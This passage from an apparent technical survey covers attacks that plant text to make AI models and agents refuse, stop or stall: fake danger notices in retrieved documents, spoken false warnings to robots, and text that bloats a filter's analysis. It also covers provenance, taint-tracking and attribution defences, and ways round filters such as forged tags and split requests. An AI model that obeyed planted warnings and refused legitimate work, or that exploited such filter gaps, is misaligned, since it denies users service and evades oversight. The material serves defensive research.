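| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the user's question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Remove retrieved passages that look like planted instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Remove passages with little relevance to the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
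| Check whether the passages support the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screen uploads for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screen uploads with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defence worked well on all three datasets. Some made matters slightly worse, probably because they removed genuine passages, leaving the model less to answer from. Checking perplexity didn't help either, since TabooRAG documents read like normal prose. Checking whether the passages support the refusal fails because the planted document supplies that support. A person reviewing the refusal with the same passages could also be misled.

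Adding every passage known to contain the answer barely reduced refusals. GPT-5.2 still refused 77.8% of the Natural Questions set, so the attack doesn't depend on pushing the right answer out of the context. None of the defences looked up whether the claimed danger existed or used information about who had uploaded the document.

The figures for GPT-5.2 may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents. When the much smaller Qwen3-32B wrote them, the success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions was 60.2%. GPT-5.2 also judged which replies were refusals, but this matters less, since people who checked 17,300 of its judgments found error rates below 1%.

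A bigger limitation is that the attacker has to predict the questions users will ask and plant a document for each. A company could realistically do this to suppress answers about one bad product review, but it would be much harder for someone who wants to disable a general-purpose assistant.

TabooRAG's results concern model refusals, and a separate filter might react differently. For example, a filter for weapons content could give an invented notice about contaminated tea a very low score. Even harmless retrieved documents can change a filter's verdict, but neither TabooRAG nor MutedRAG measured the verdicts of a separate filter. Zhang and colleagues did, but with text in the user's template. Shafran and colleagues came across one clear filter error by accident, when Gemini 1.5 Pro's filter for sexual content blocked a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place, with no attack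 under way.

### Spoken warnings

False warnings can also reach a model through a microphone. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a model that receives a picture of the room, a task and a transcript of the microphone's audio. The attacker plays a short, ordinary safety warning through a nearby speaker. The models tested were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. With no defence, the five most effective phrases made the robot stop in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model.

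Several different warnings usually worked better than one warning repeated. Three different phrases stopped InternVL3.5 in 79% of trials, while the same phrase used three times stopped it in 29%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the model treats different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though they all come from one speaker. Warnings worked less often when the camera could check them. A warning about a spill on the floor worked 2.4% of the time across all conditions, compared with 10.9% for one about an overheating motor, which no camera would show. TabooRAG may also benefit from claims that are hard to check, since a model with only the retrieved passages can't verify that an investigation exists.

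Telling the models to distrust all audio cut full stops to between 2% and 30%, but Qwen3-VL then spent most trials acknowledging the warning instead of doing its task. When these delays and false alerts to people are also counted, the attack disrupted 98% of Qwen3-VL's trials, about 31 percentage points more than with no injected speech. The instruction also left all four models responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Another defence, which required several warnings within five seconds, eliminated Gemini's full stops, but Gemini still raised a false alert or merely acknowledged the warning in 39% of trials.

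No separate filter was involved in these trials, and safety training may not have been the main cause either. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL with the internal directions associated with refusal removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. In this model, a general tendency to follow instructions seems to be enough to cause the stops. This is a reason not to attribute every such failure to safety training, though it doesn't refute Li and colleagues' explanation of TabooRAG, which concerns refusals to answer questions.

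### Keeping a filter busy

Planted text can also stop an agent by prolonging its filter's analysis, without making the filter reach the wrong verdict. Some agents use a second language model as a filter. Before each action, it reads the context, writes an analysis and then allows or blocks the action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that imitates the headings and checklists of such an analysis. The filter treats them as part of its task and works through them at great length while the agent waits.

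The text was developed on one open filter, TS-Guard-8B, and tried on eight other models instructed to act as filters. It made the analyses 13 to 63 times longer. Six earlier methods, most of which try to distract a model with an unrelated problem, lengthened the analyses by at most 20%. In complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 times the normal time for an agent operating a desktop computer and 148 times for a group of agents working together.

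Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the filter finally gives the right verdict, so their figures don't measure false positives. The figures also don't apply to every filter. The linear probe in Anthropic's system, for example, outputs only a number, so it has no written analysis for planted text to lengthen.

A delay can still turn into a block. If the operator sets a time limit and the filter exceeds it, the system must either let the action through unchecked, which gives attackers a way past the filter, or stop it, which denies service to a user whose request nobody has judged harmful. When many agents share one filter, one planted document can also delay the checks on other agents' actions. The developer's review could then time out because of a document in someone else's context, and a search through everything her own assistant had read would not find it.

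## How can a system record where each part of the context came from?

Provenance is a record of where a segment of text came from and what anyone has done to it since. The best time to record the source is when the segment enters the context, because the software has just requested it from a particular tool, file or address. Once a program has combined the segment with the rest of the context, a reviewer may have little except the writing style to identify its source. The interfaces that AI companies offer already carry some of this information, though they often rely on the application's developer to report it accurately.

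### A label for the package file

A basic label can have just three parts. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside an agent and labels every sentence that enters the context. Each label gives the type of source (such as user prompt, web content, tool result or memory), a value that identifies the particular source, such as a web address or file name, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence starts at 1, because the software has just received the text, and falls only later, when the system has to estimate which source a sentence in the answer drew on.

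An address alone isn't enough for a later check, because the text at that address can change. For each note that an agent saves between sessions, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also records who wrote it, when, which earlier notes it came from, and a hash of the original data. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Most of these fields also suit a file.

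In the hypothetical developer's package, the file with the weapons comment could have the following record. The names and values are invented. The provider is the company that runs the model and its safety filters.

| Field | Value | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | No. 14 of 22 in the request | The provider |
| Source type | Tool result | The assistant's software |
| Tool | File reader | The assistant's software |
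| Address | example-parser 2.4.1, src/loader.py | The assistant's software |
| Package publisher | Account "ep-maintainer" | The package index |
| Author of the text | Unknown | Nobody |
| Time | 12 June 2026, 14:03:27 UTC | The assistant's software |
| Hash of the file | 7c1e09…b25d | Anyone with the same file |
| User message before the call | "Check this package for security problems" | The provider |
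| Signature | Made with the assistant's key | Anyone with the matching public key |

The record needs separate fields for the publisher and the author. The Shai-Hulud worms published infected packages with stolen keys, so a record that treated the publisher as the author would blame one of the victims. An organisation can identify the author more reliably for documents it manages itself. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that records which documents informed an AI interaction, who wrote them, and whether anyone has tampered with them since. That could work for the package documentation kept by the developer's employer, but not for a file from a stranger.

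The hash lets a reviewer download version 2.4.1 again and check that the file is the one the assistant read. Hashes would also have helped readers of Aphyr's blog, where Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. Readers could have compared hashes to check whether the two texts differed, but they would have needed a saved copy of the text Claude read to see how, since nobody can reconstruct a page from its hash.

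### Message roles and tool results

The role on a message is the simplest origin label already in use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs models from several companies on a service called Bedrock and sells configurable filters for it, called Guardrails. One Guardrails interface lets an application send text to be scored without running a model. AWS's *Concepts*, a guide to that interface, explains that the role "labels the origin of the content", but the only roles are system, user and assistant. Because there is no role for a web page or a file, an application checking the package file has to mislabel it as one of these three.

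When Claude uses Anthropic's web fetch tool, the result comes back in a separate block, where Anthropic records the page's address, title, full text and retrieval time. Results from the search tool include the address, the title and the date the site last changed. An application that saves these blocks already has most of the sample record and can calculate the hash itself.

If the application copies the file's text into the user's message, it loses the address, the time, the name of the tool and the boundary between the developer's question and the stranger's comment.

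On Bedrock, copying can also determine whether a filter checks the comment at all. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, when an application uses tools through Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations, a guardrail evaluates ordinary text in messages but skips tool results. The guardrail would therefore skip the weapons comment in a tool result, but the comment could cause a block if the application had pasted it into a message. As a result, when a file does cause an input block on this interface, its text is likely to be in a message, where it looks like the user's own.

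### Prompt Shields

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a filter that looks for attempts to manipulate a model. An application sends it the user's text in one field and a list of documents in another, and the filter returns one true-or-false verdict for the user's text and one for each document. If the developer's assistant sent her question and twenty package files, and only the seventh file was flagged, a reviewer would know to open that file first.

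A true verdict means that the classifier found something in that field that looked like an attack, but it doesn't include a score or a position in the text. Prompt Shields doesn't check for dangerous subject matter, which other filters handle, so a weapons filter could block a request after Prompt Shields had cleared every document. The Hades comment might trigger both kinds of filter, since it imitates instructions to a model, and Microsoft counts commands that "make the model unusable to the user" as document attacks. TabooRAG's invented notice about contaminated tea gives no commands, so a filter that looks for attacks has little to detect.

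The verdict also doesn't identify who wrote the attack. In Microsoft's documentation, the attacker is the user if the attack is in the prompt and a third party if it is in a document. If the assistant puts the package file in the user's field, the result is a "user prompt attack", and the developer appears to have attacked the model. If a user writes a malicious document and uploads it, the attack is wrongly attributed to a third party.

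Microsoft warns in *Prompt Shields* that the filter may flag legitimate prompts. On Foundry, results distinguish "detected" from "filtered", so a log can show that a check found something but didn't stop the request. Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning if there are too many false positives. This is a sensible use of origin labels, provided outsiders can't add text to those sources.

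### Input tags on Bedrock

Bedrock's input tags look similar, but they mark which parts of a prompt a guardrail should check, not where those parts came from. The application adds the tags, and the guardrail skips any untagged text. The examples in AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* leave system prompts and search results from trusted documentation untagged, so the tags end up around the user's questions. A careful application would also tag the package file, because a stranger wrote it, and the file and the developer's question would then have the same tag.

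If a prompt has no tags, the guardrail checks all of it, except that the filter for prompt attacks doesn't work without tags on the two Bedrock interfaces that use them. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains why with the example of a banking assistant. The bank's instructions begin by telling the model that it is a banking assistant designed to help users. An attacker tells the model that it is a chemistry expert designed to assist users, then asks how to make sulfuric acid. The two openings have nearly the same form, but the first is legitimate because the bank wrote it. The filter can't distinguish them by wording alone, so it needs tags that mark the user's text.

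Tags inside a prompt are also easy to forge if an attacker can predict them. A user could type the closing tag and add text after it, which the guardrail would skip. AWS therefore recommends giving the tag a new random suffix in every request. This also helps against files with a closing tag hidden in them.

After a block, the guardrail's report identifies the rule that was triggered but not necessarily the text that triggered it. In AWS's example, a guardrail bans the topic of heavy metal, and the application marks one of two sentences for checking. The report names the topic and shows that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters. The cause is obvious because only one short sentence was marked, but if the application had marked twenty files, the same report would not show which of them caused the block.

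AWS gives exact positions for only some findings. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows that the scoring interface reports which message and block contain an email address, and the characters where the address begins and ends. For violence or a prompt attack, the interface gives only a score for the category, possibly because an email address sits in one place, while a whole passage can make a text violent. An application could still get a score for each file by sending each one in a separate request, but it would miss triggers that depend on a combination of files.

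### Who can vouch for a label?

Anthropic can vouch for the address of a page that its own tool retrieved. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that the company's API, not the customer's software, gets the text from the address. The resulting label is first-hand evidence of what that address returned, but it doesn't establish who wrote the page.

For most other text, the provider relies on the application to report the source accurately. Anthropic also accepts blocks of search results from a customer's own collection, and each citation then carries the source and title the customer provided. In a 2025 code example from Anthropic, a programmer types the address of a documentation page next to some text and puts both in a user message. The block would look just as convincing with a different address. Anthropic's service for managed agents accepts such blocks only in tool results, which keeps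 the documents out of the user's messages, but the provider still relies on the customer to give the correct address.

AWS lets administrators decide how far to trust such claims. When a company applies a guardrail to every application its staff build, the "selective" setting follows the tags and the "comprehensive" setting ignores them. AWS recommends "comprehensive" for companies that don't want to rely on callers to mark the right content. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that an application could otherwise bypass the guardrail by tagging only part of its input. Similarly, if a filter used origin labels and was more lenient with third-party text, people would have a reason to label their forbidden requests as documents.

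Text that the user pastes in is even harder to trace. If the developer pastes in the weapons comment to ask about it, the message did come from her, without any deception. A chat application could record that the text arrived in a single paste, but not where she copied it from. If the assistant had opened the same file earlier, searching the log for the pasted text would find the match. Comparing hashes wouldn't, because the hash of one paragraph is unrelated to the hash of the whole file.

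*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and sorts records by how they arose. Software can write a record as the event happens, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. The survey treats declarations as the weakest evidence. If the developer's assistant tells her that the strange paragraph came from loader.py, that is a declaration and the assistant may have named the wrong file, so the tool call in the log is better evidence.

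### Signatures and logs

A digital signature makes later changes to a label detectable. The signer uses a private key to produce a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since it was signed. In Ouyang and Hou's design, the user, the agent and each tool can have separate keys, and the signature covers every other field. Someone who later changed the file name or the time would need the signer's private key to hide the change.

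The valid signature on the package file would show that the assistant's file reader delivered exactly that text, including the weapons comment. Ouyang and Hou found this limit when they tested signatures alone against three scripted attacks on an agent's memory. Signatures stopped the attack in which the planted entries came from a writer without a registered key. They failed against the other two. In one, the text arrived through a permitted route, and in the other, the agent wrote the harmful entry itself after reading planted material.

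Signatures also don't stop whoever holds the key from lying. If the company that built the assistant controls the file reader's key, it can sign a false address. The provider still gets a statement that the company can't later alter or disown, which is useful in a dispute but doesn't prove the address was right.

Someone can also hide evidence by deleting a record, and a signature on the remaining records won't reveal that. Append-only logs address this problem. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that writes one line to a log for every tool call and never changes earlier lines. The agent has no control over the log, and when the software can't determine which step touched a file, it records the uncertainty instead of guessing. Such a log would probably have shortened the twelve-hour search by Jacobs, who operated the Wikipedia agent, because the same talk page would have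 appeared near the end of each dead session.

However, the log is in the user's own project folder, and if the user can edit it, a provider has little reason to trust a promise never to change a line. Ouyang and Hou use a Merkle tree to make changes detectable. A program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of n entries takes about log₂ n other hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. The system deletes an entry by adding a marker that names it and gives the reason, while keeping the original entry's hash in the tree. Someone outside must have a copy of the root, because otherwise a person who controls the whole log could rebuild it with different contents without being detected.

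A user can't alter a log on the provider's servers. The log can show what text arrived, in which message and when, and which filter stopped the request, but not what happened on the developer's computer before that. If her assistant pasted the file into her message, the log would contain the same mistake. The developer would also have to trust the provider's copy. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other tamper protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, and conclude that such a record is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. If the provider gave her the root at the time of the block, she could later detect a changed entry, but an appeal would need more than an unaltered list of sources.

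### Marks for the model

Some origin marks help the model tell sources apart but give a reviewer little to use. Spotlighting, an optional feature of Prompt Shields, rewrites documents in base-64, a code that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. The model can still read the text, but the encoding distinguishes it from the user's words and makes the model less likely to obey instructions in it. Microsoft calls this a "continuous signal of provenance" and reports that it cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2% in experiments with GPT models. The encoding makes documents longer, and the model sometimes mentions it in replies, which can confuse users.

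The encoding treats every document the same way, so it doesn't distinguish the package file from a web page. It also contains no address, time or hash, and a separate filter may still trigger a block. A log, by contrast, may be complete and correct but have no effect on how the model processes the text.

Ouyang and Hou's system connects the two by putting a marker around each saved note it retrieves, with a trust level and the first eight characters of the entry's identifier. The trust level is meant for the model and the software that approves its actions, while a reviewer can use the identifier to find the signed record. The package file would match its record as long as the text hadn't changed since it arrived. If the assistant saved a summary of the file in its notes, the summary would have a different hash and the assistant would be recorded as its writer, so a reviewer could trace it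 to the stranger's comment only through a link to the earlier record.

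## Does a record of origin survive when a model rewrites the text?

A record of origin can survive a rewrite if software marks everything a model writes with the origin of everything the model read. But these marks spread fast, and after a few steps nearly every text carries the same mark. Researchers have found ways to slow the spread, and a system called NeuroTaint can often trace rewritten text to its source days later. Researchers built these tools to stop agents from, for example, sending an email on a stranger's orders, so only some of the work helps explain why a safety filter blocked a request.

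### The joining rule

Taint tracking is much older than language models. Programs mix data from many sources, and security researchers wanted to know whether secret data could leak or untrusted data could reach a sensitive operation. In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning arranged security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single lowest label that covers both. Later tools attached labels to data while a program ran. TaintDroid, for example, tracked private data through Android apps. When an app copied a value, the copy kept the label, and when an app combined two values, the result got the labels of both.

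Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the same rule to AI agents. In the simplest version, a text is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from several inputs gets the least trusted label among them:

label of the result = label of input 1 ⊔ label of input 2 ⊔ …

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join of two labels, which is the lowest label that covers both. A label can also be a list of everyone who may have written the text. Joining two labels then means merging their lists, so a text based on one document by Ann and Bob and another by Bob and Carol gets the label "Ann, Bob, Carol".

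The next table traces the file with the weapons comment through three steps. In the last step, the hypothetical developer returns the next day and asks which licence the package has. The assistant finds the answer in her employer's documentation but has also loaded its saved notes.

| Step | What the model reads | Trust label of the result | Possible writers of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader returns loader.py | Nothing yet | Untrusted | Stranger |
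| The assistant saves a summary of the file | System instructions, developer's question, loader.py | Untrusted | Assistant's maker, developer, stranger |
| The assistant answers the licence question | System instructions, new question, saved summary, employer's documentation | Untrusted | Assistant's maker, developer, stranger, employer |

The record of origin survives any amount of rewriting in the sense that the summary still gets the right label. The rule depends only on what the model read, so it doesn't matter that the summary's hash is different from the file's or that the two may not share a single sentence.

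The drawback is that the licence answer, which needed nothing from the stranger, has the same label as a word-for-word copy of the weapons comment would have. TaintDroid could be more exact because it tracked which values an app combined. That isn't possible with a language model because any input token can influence any output token, according to DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University lab. A cautious tracker therefore has to assume that every input token influenced every output token.

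### When every label is the same

Security researchers call this problem label creep. A chat application resends the conversation with each message, so one untrusted file taints every later answer. If the assistant saves notes, the taint carries over into new conversations. Naming the possible writers in the label helps only for a while. Once the assistant has opened twenty files by twenty people, the label on every sentence it writes lists all twenty. The label includes every possible source, but it no longer distinguishes one text from another.

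The labels also never become more trusted by themselves. In *APPA* (2026), a tracking system for agents, a run's label can only move towards less trusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far labels spread when several agents share a job. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, had some calls bring in sensitive data, and counted how many calls ended up with the sensitive label. The simulation ran no language models and tracked secrecy rather than trust, but the rule for joining labels is the same.

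The share of calls that were marked depended on how the agents were arranged. When four of the 20 calls brought in sensitive data, the share was about five percentage points higher if all messages passed through one coordinator than if agents contacted each other directly. Dividing the work among more agents lowered the share, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But no arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove them.

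### Keeping strangers' text away from the decisions

One remedy is to keep all untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Costa and colleagues do this in FIDES, a Microsoft system that builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which has access to tools.

In FIDES, the developer's review could run like this:

1. The planner, the model that chooses the next step, reads her request and calls the file reader.
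2. The software notices that loader.py is less trusted than the conversation so far. It stores the file in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner sends the variable to a second, quarantined model with the instruction to list any security problems. The quarantined model reads the file but can't use tools.
4. The software stores the list in another variable, marked as untrusted, and the planner can pass it on by name without reading it.

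The conversation stays trusted because the planner has read nothing written by a stranger. The planner can therefore still email the developer's manager, even with the untrusted list in the body. The rule is that strangers must not influence whether an email is sent or who receives it.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the file before it can choose the next step. It can then query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, because a yes or no carries only one bit of information, too little to contain a planted instruction. An administrator can allow the planner to act on such answers, which gives the system a limited way to remove labels.

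FIDES protects the planner but not the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues mention that an email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. A malicious package could likewise make it report no security problems, and the review would be worthless even though its labels were correct.

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion using AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the model. Attackers' instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without label checks and never against an agent with them. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

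| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four settings, label checks cut the basic agent's score from 84% to 42%, an example of label creep. FIDES recovered about eight points of that. Its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points with o1, an early reasoning model that was better at handling the variables. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But some failures were intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

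CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed in 2025, makes the separation stricter by having a model write the plan as a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program is written in a restricted version of Python, and that CaMeL labels each piece of data by its origin as the program runs and checks those labels before every tool call. For the package, the plan might be a loop that reads each file, asks for its security problems and adds the answer to a report. A comment in loader.py could corrupt one answer but couldn't add a step to the program. The restricted language still has some Python features, such as errors that can redirect a program, that make it hard to prove where data can go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore suggests replacing it with a simpler language made for the purpose.

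Data can also influence an assistant's actions without being copied. For example, the assistant might open a second file only because loader.py mentioned it, even though nothing from loader.py appears in that file. Costa and colleagues chose not to track this kind of influence fully because doing so would block too many ordinary tool calls. *SPA* (2026), another system that plans before it reads, does track it. Each step inherits the label of whatever determined that it would run, so everything inside a loop over an untrusted list of files counts as untrusted. This makes the record more complete but also marks more material as untrusted.

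### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Permissive propagation lets the model read everything and then tries to remove the labels of inputs it didn't need. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do it by asking the model to answer twice. For the licence question, the method would work as follows:

1. The model answers from the full context, and the answer provisionally counts as untrusted.
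2. The software takes out the untrusted texts, here the saved summary, and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the model answers again from the trusted texts alone.
4. The developer gets the second answer, which now counts as trusted.

The test in the second step is

U(answer | all texts) − U(answer | trusted texts) ≤ λ

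where U is the negative of perplexity, so it is higher when the model finds the answer less surprising, and λ is the loss that the operator will accept. The employer's documentation gives the licence, so the answer should pass.

A wrong estimate can make the second answer worse, but the new label is still correct because the model that wrote that answer never saw the untrusted texts. A request to summarise loader.py would fail the test because the model can't summarise the file without reading it, so the summary would rightly stay untrusted.

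Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on Llama-2, a model family from 2023. One test paired reliable and unreliable news articles on similar subjects. The smaller Llama-2 improved 57% of the labels that could be improved, but in 23% of those cases it had dropped an article that the answer needed. In another test, the software had to find every combination of 14 documents that was enough to answer a question. It found the complete set of combinations 86% of the time. When asked directly which documents mattered, the larger Llama-2 was right 13% of the time, so its own account of its sources was unreliable, though newer models may do better.

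In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the second answer by recording the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each position in a text draws on the positions before it. They prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention that leads from one to the other. But attention alone doesn't prove use, because models also attend to inputs they don't use. They therefore train a classifier on labelled examples to recognise which inputs the model used, and set its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of those inputs.

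Sightline was tested on prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source projects, with realistic values filled in. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. On an agent working through AgentDojo tasks under attack, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real connections. The best of seven rival methods removed 38%. Sightline takes a fraction of a second per call. If a closed model doesn't reveal its attention, an open model's can be used instead with little loss of accuracy.

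However, half of the unnecessary labels remained, and wrongly dropping a label is more serious in Sightline than in Siddiqui and colleagues' method. Sightline keeps the original answer, so when it wrongly drops a label, the developer gets text that a stranger influenced, with no sign of that influence.

### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that searches the log of a finished run for connections between sources (tools that bring in outside text) and sinks (tools that can do damage, such as those that send email or run code). It builds a provenance graph in which each point is a tool call with its inputs, labels and session. Each line records the source involved and the type and strength of the evidence connecting the two points.

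When an assistant saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint stores the note's labels with it. NeuroTaint also saves the whole graph at the end of the session. If the assistant retrieves the note days later, NeuroTaint restores the labels. The developer's saved summary can therefore be traced to loader.py through its stored label.

Retrieving a marked note doesn't count as a finding, so NeuroTaint avoids some of the over-marking. It waits until the agent uses a sink and then looks for copied content in four ways:

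- NeuroTaint adds a random code to each text when it arrives. If the code turns up in an outgoing email, the email copied from that text.
- It looks for shared wording. An overlap of 15% of the shorter text is normally enough.
- It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares those. This can catch a paraphrase or a translation that has no wording in common with the source.
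- It splits long sources into short pieces and compares each one, since a single paragraph in a long file would barely affect the meaning of the whole.

If none of these checks finds anything, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. If not, the source probably influenced the decision, even though none of its content appears in the result. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent, because the model only predicts what the agent would have done and also rates its confidence in its own prediction.

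Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labelled such connections, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build agents. In half of the scenarios, text from the source reaches or influences the sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522.

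The table below shows some of the results. In the last two rows there was no connection to find, so every flag is a false positive.

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the wording copied | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Meaning kept through several rewrites | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Text reused in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision, nothing copied | 40 | 37 | 17 |
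| Source and sink both used, no connection | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Same topic, no connection | 14 | 14 | 9 |

FIDES's 94 false alarms are another example of over-marking. FIDES treats any path from a source to a sink as a connection, which is reasonable for a system that has to prevent attacks but a poor way to find out what happened. To some extent, then, the benchmark compares a tool for preventing attacks with one for investigating them.

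There are other reasons to be cautious about the gap. The team that built NeuroTaint also wrote the scenarios and decided the right answers, although it fixed those answers before comparing the two systems. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with how it was connected to them than a limit of the method. Without those four, its score would be about 0.58, still far behind NeuroTaint's. On two older benchmarks that test only whether an agent did something unsafe, the two systems were practically tied.

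NeuroTaint's worst result matters most for the developer. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's text only shared a topic with the source. If she asks about password theft and three files in the package mention it, the assistant's answer will resemble all three, whatever it was based on.

The main results also come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the connections in the answer key. Part of that drop occurred because the stronger model often didn't carry out the planted instructions, so there was less to find.

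### When the endpoint is a filter's verdict

All the endpoints in TaintBench are tool calls. Costa and colleagues also check labels just before a tool call and treat a reply to the user as harmless, though they note that a system could check earlier. *SPA* also checks the labels on text before displaying it, which is a little closer to explaining a safety filter's verdict, but none of the three tries to do that.

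The joining rule still works, but it is little help in tracing a block to its source. An input check reads the entire context, so its verdict depends on every segment and gets the least trusted label among them. In the developer's case, that label would be "untrusted" from the moment the assistant opened its first file, even if the filter had let the request through or her own question had caused the block.

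The label "trusted" is also a problem. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy because they want to protect the user from strangers, but a safety filter also has to protect other people from users. Marking the developer's message as trusted would prejudge part of what a reviewer is trying to find out. Labels that list possible writers are better here because they show where a text came from without classifying anyone as trustworthy.

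Permissive propagation can even drop the label of the text that triggered a block. Suppose the assistant ignores the weapons comment and writes a sound review based on the surrounding code. A permissive method could correctly drop the comment's label because the comment didn't affect the review. But a separate filter reading the same context may still have blocked the request because of that comment. The text that influences an answer can differ from the text that triggers a filter, so labels calculated to trace one shouldn't be reused to trace the other.

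Model refusals raise a similar difficulty. Xu and colleagues count a refusal as a case where an input does not reach the output. This makes sense for tracking content, because "I can't help with that" usually repeats nothing from the file. But a TabooRAG document works by describing an invented danger that causes such a refusal. Someone who used Sightline's definition to investigate the refusal could conclude that the planted document did not contribute to it.

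NeuroTaint looks for copied content in text, so it has nothing to search in a verdict, which is only a category and perhaps a score. It could help when an output check cuts the assistant off mid-sentence. If the unfinished answer quotes the weapons comment, the shared wording traces the quote to loader.py. But the match shows only where the words came from, and something else in the conversation may have triggered the filter.

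The influence test carries over better and could become more reliable. NeuroTaint has to ask a model to guess what an agent would have done, but a provider can replace the comment with neutral text, run its own filter again and compare the scores. Wang and colleagues caution that something can influence a decision without justifying it, so even a large change in the score wouldn't show that the block was right.

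Tracking origin through memory works almost the same way whether the last event is an email or a block. A label stored with the test string in the Wikipedia agent's saved context would have shown its operator that the string came from the talk page.

Separating control from data may help the most, although Costa and colleagues designed it for another purpose and tested it only against planted instructions. If the quarantined model reads one file at a time, each request to the provider contains one file and a short question from the planner. A filter that reacts to the weapons comment would then block only the request containing loader.py. The developer would get a review of every other file, and anyone looking for the trigger would have to examine two texts instead of 22. The software would still have to report loader.py as unchecked. Reading files separately could also make the filter miss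 a forbidden request that someone had split across several files.

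## Can the text that caused a block be identified afterwards?

Anyone who can rerun the same filter with parts of the context removed can probably identify the text that caused a block. If the filter's score drops sharply when one file is removed, that file helped cause the block. Attribution methods make this comparison systematically, and in experiments the best of them find nearly all the texts an attacker has planted. However, researchers built these methods mainly to explain a model's answers, and there is much less evidence on how well they explain a separate filter's decisions.

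### Three ways to score a segment

Suppose a reviewer at the provider has the full context of the hypothetical developer's blocked request and can run the filter on any part of it. The filter is then a function v that takes a set of segments and returns the score for a context containing only those segments. If N is the set of all segments, v(N) is the score that led to the block, and v(∅) is the score for an empty context.

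A segment's leave-one-out score is the amount by which the filter's score falls when the reviewer removes that segment and keeps everything else:

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Its single-segment score is the amount by which the filter's score rises when the segment is the only one in the context:

single-segment(i) = v(i) − v(∅)

A segment's leave-one-out and single-segment scores can differ a lot. In the earlier example, the weapons comment raised the score of the developer's context from 0.6 to 0.85, so the comment's leave-one-out score is 0.25. The comment scored 0.5 by itself, so its single-segment score is 0.5 if an empty context scores 0.

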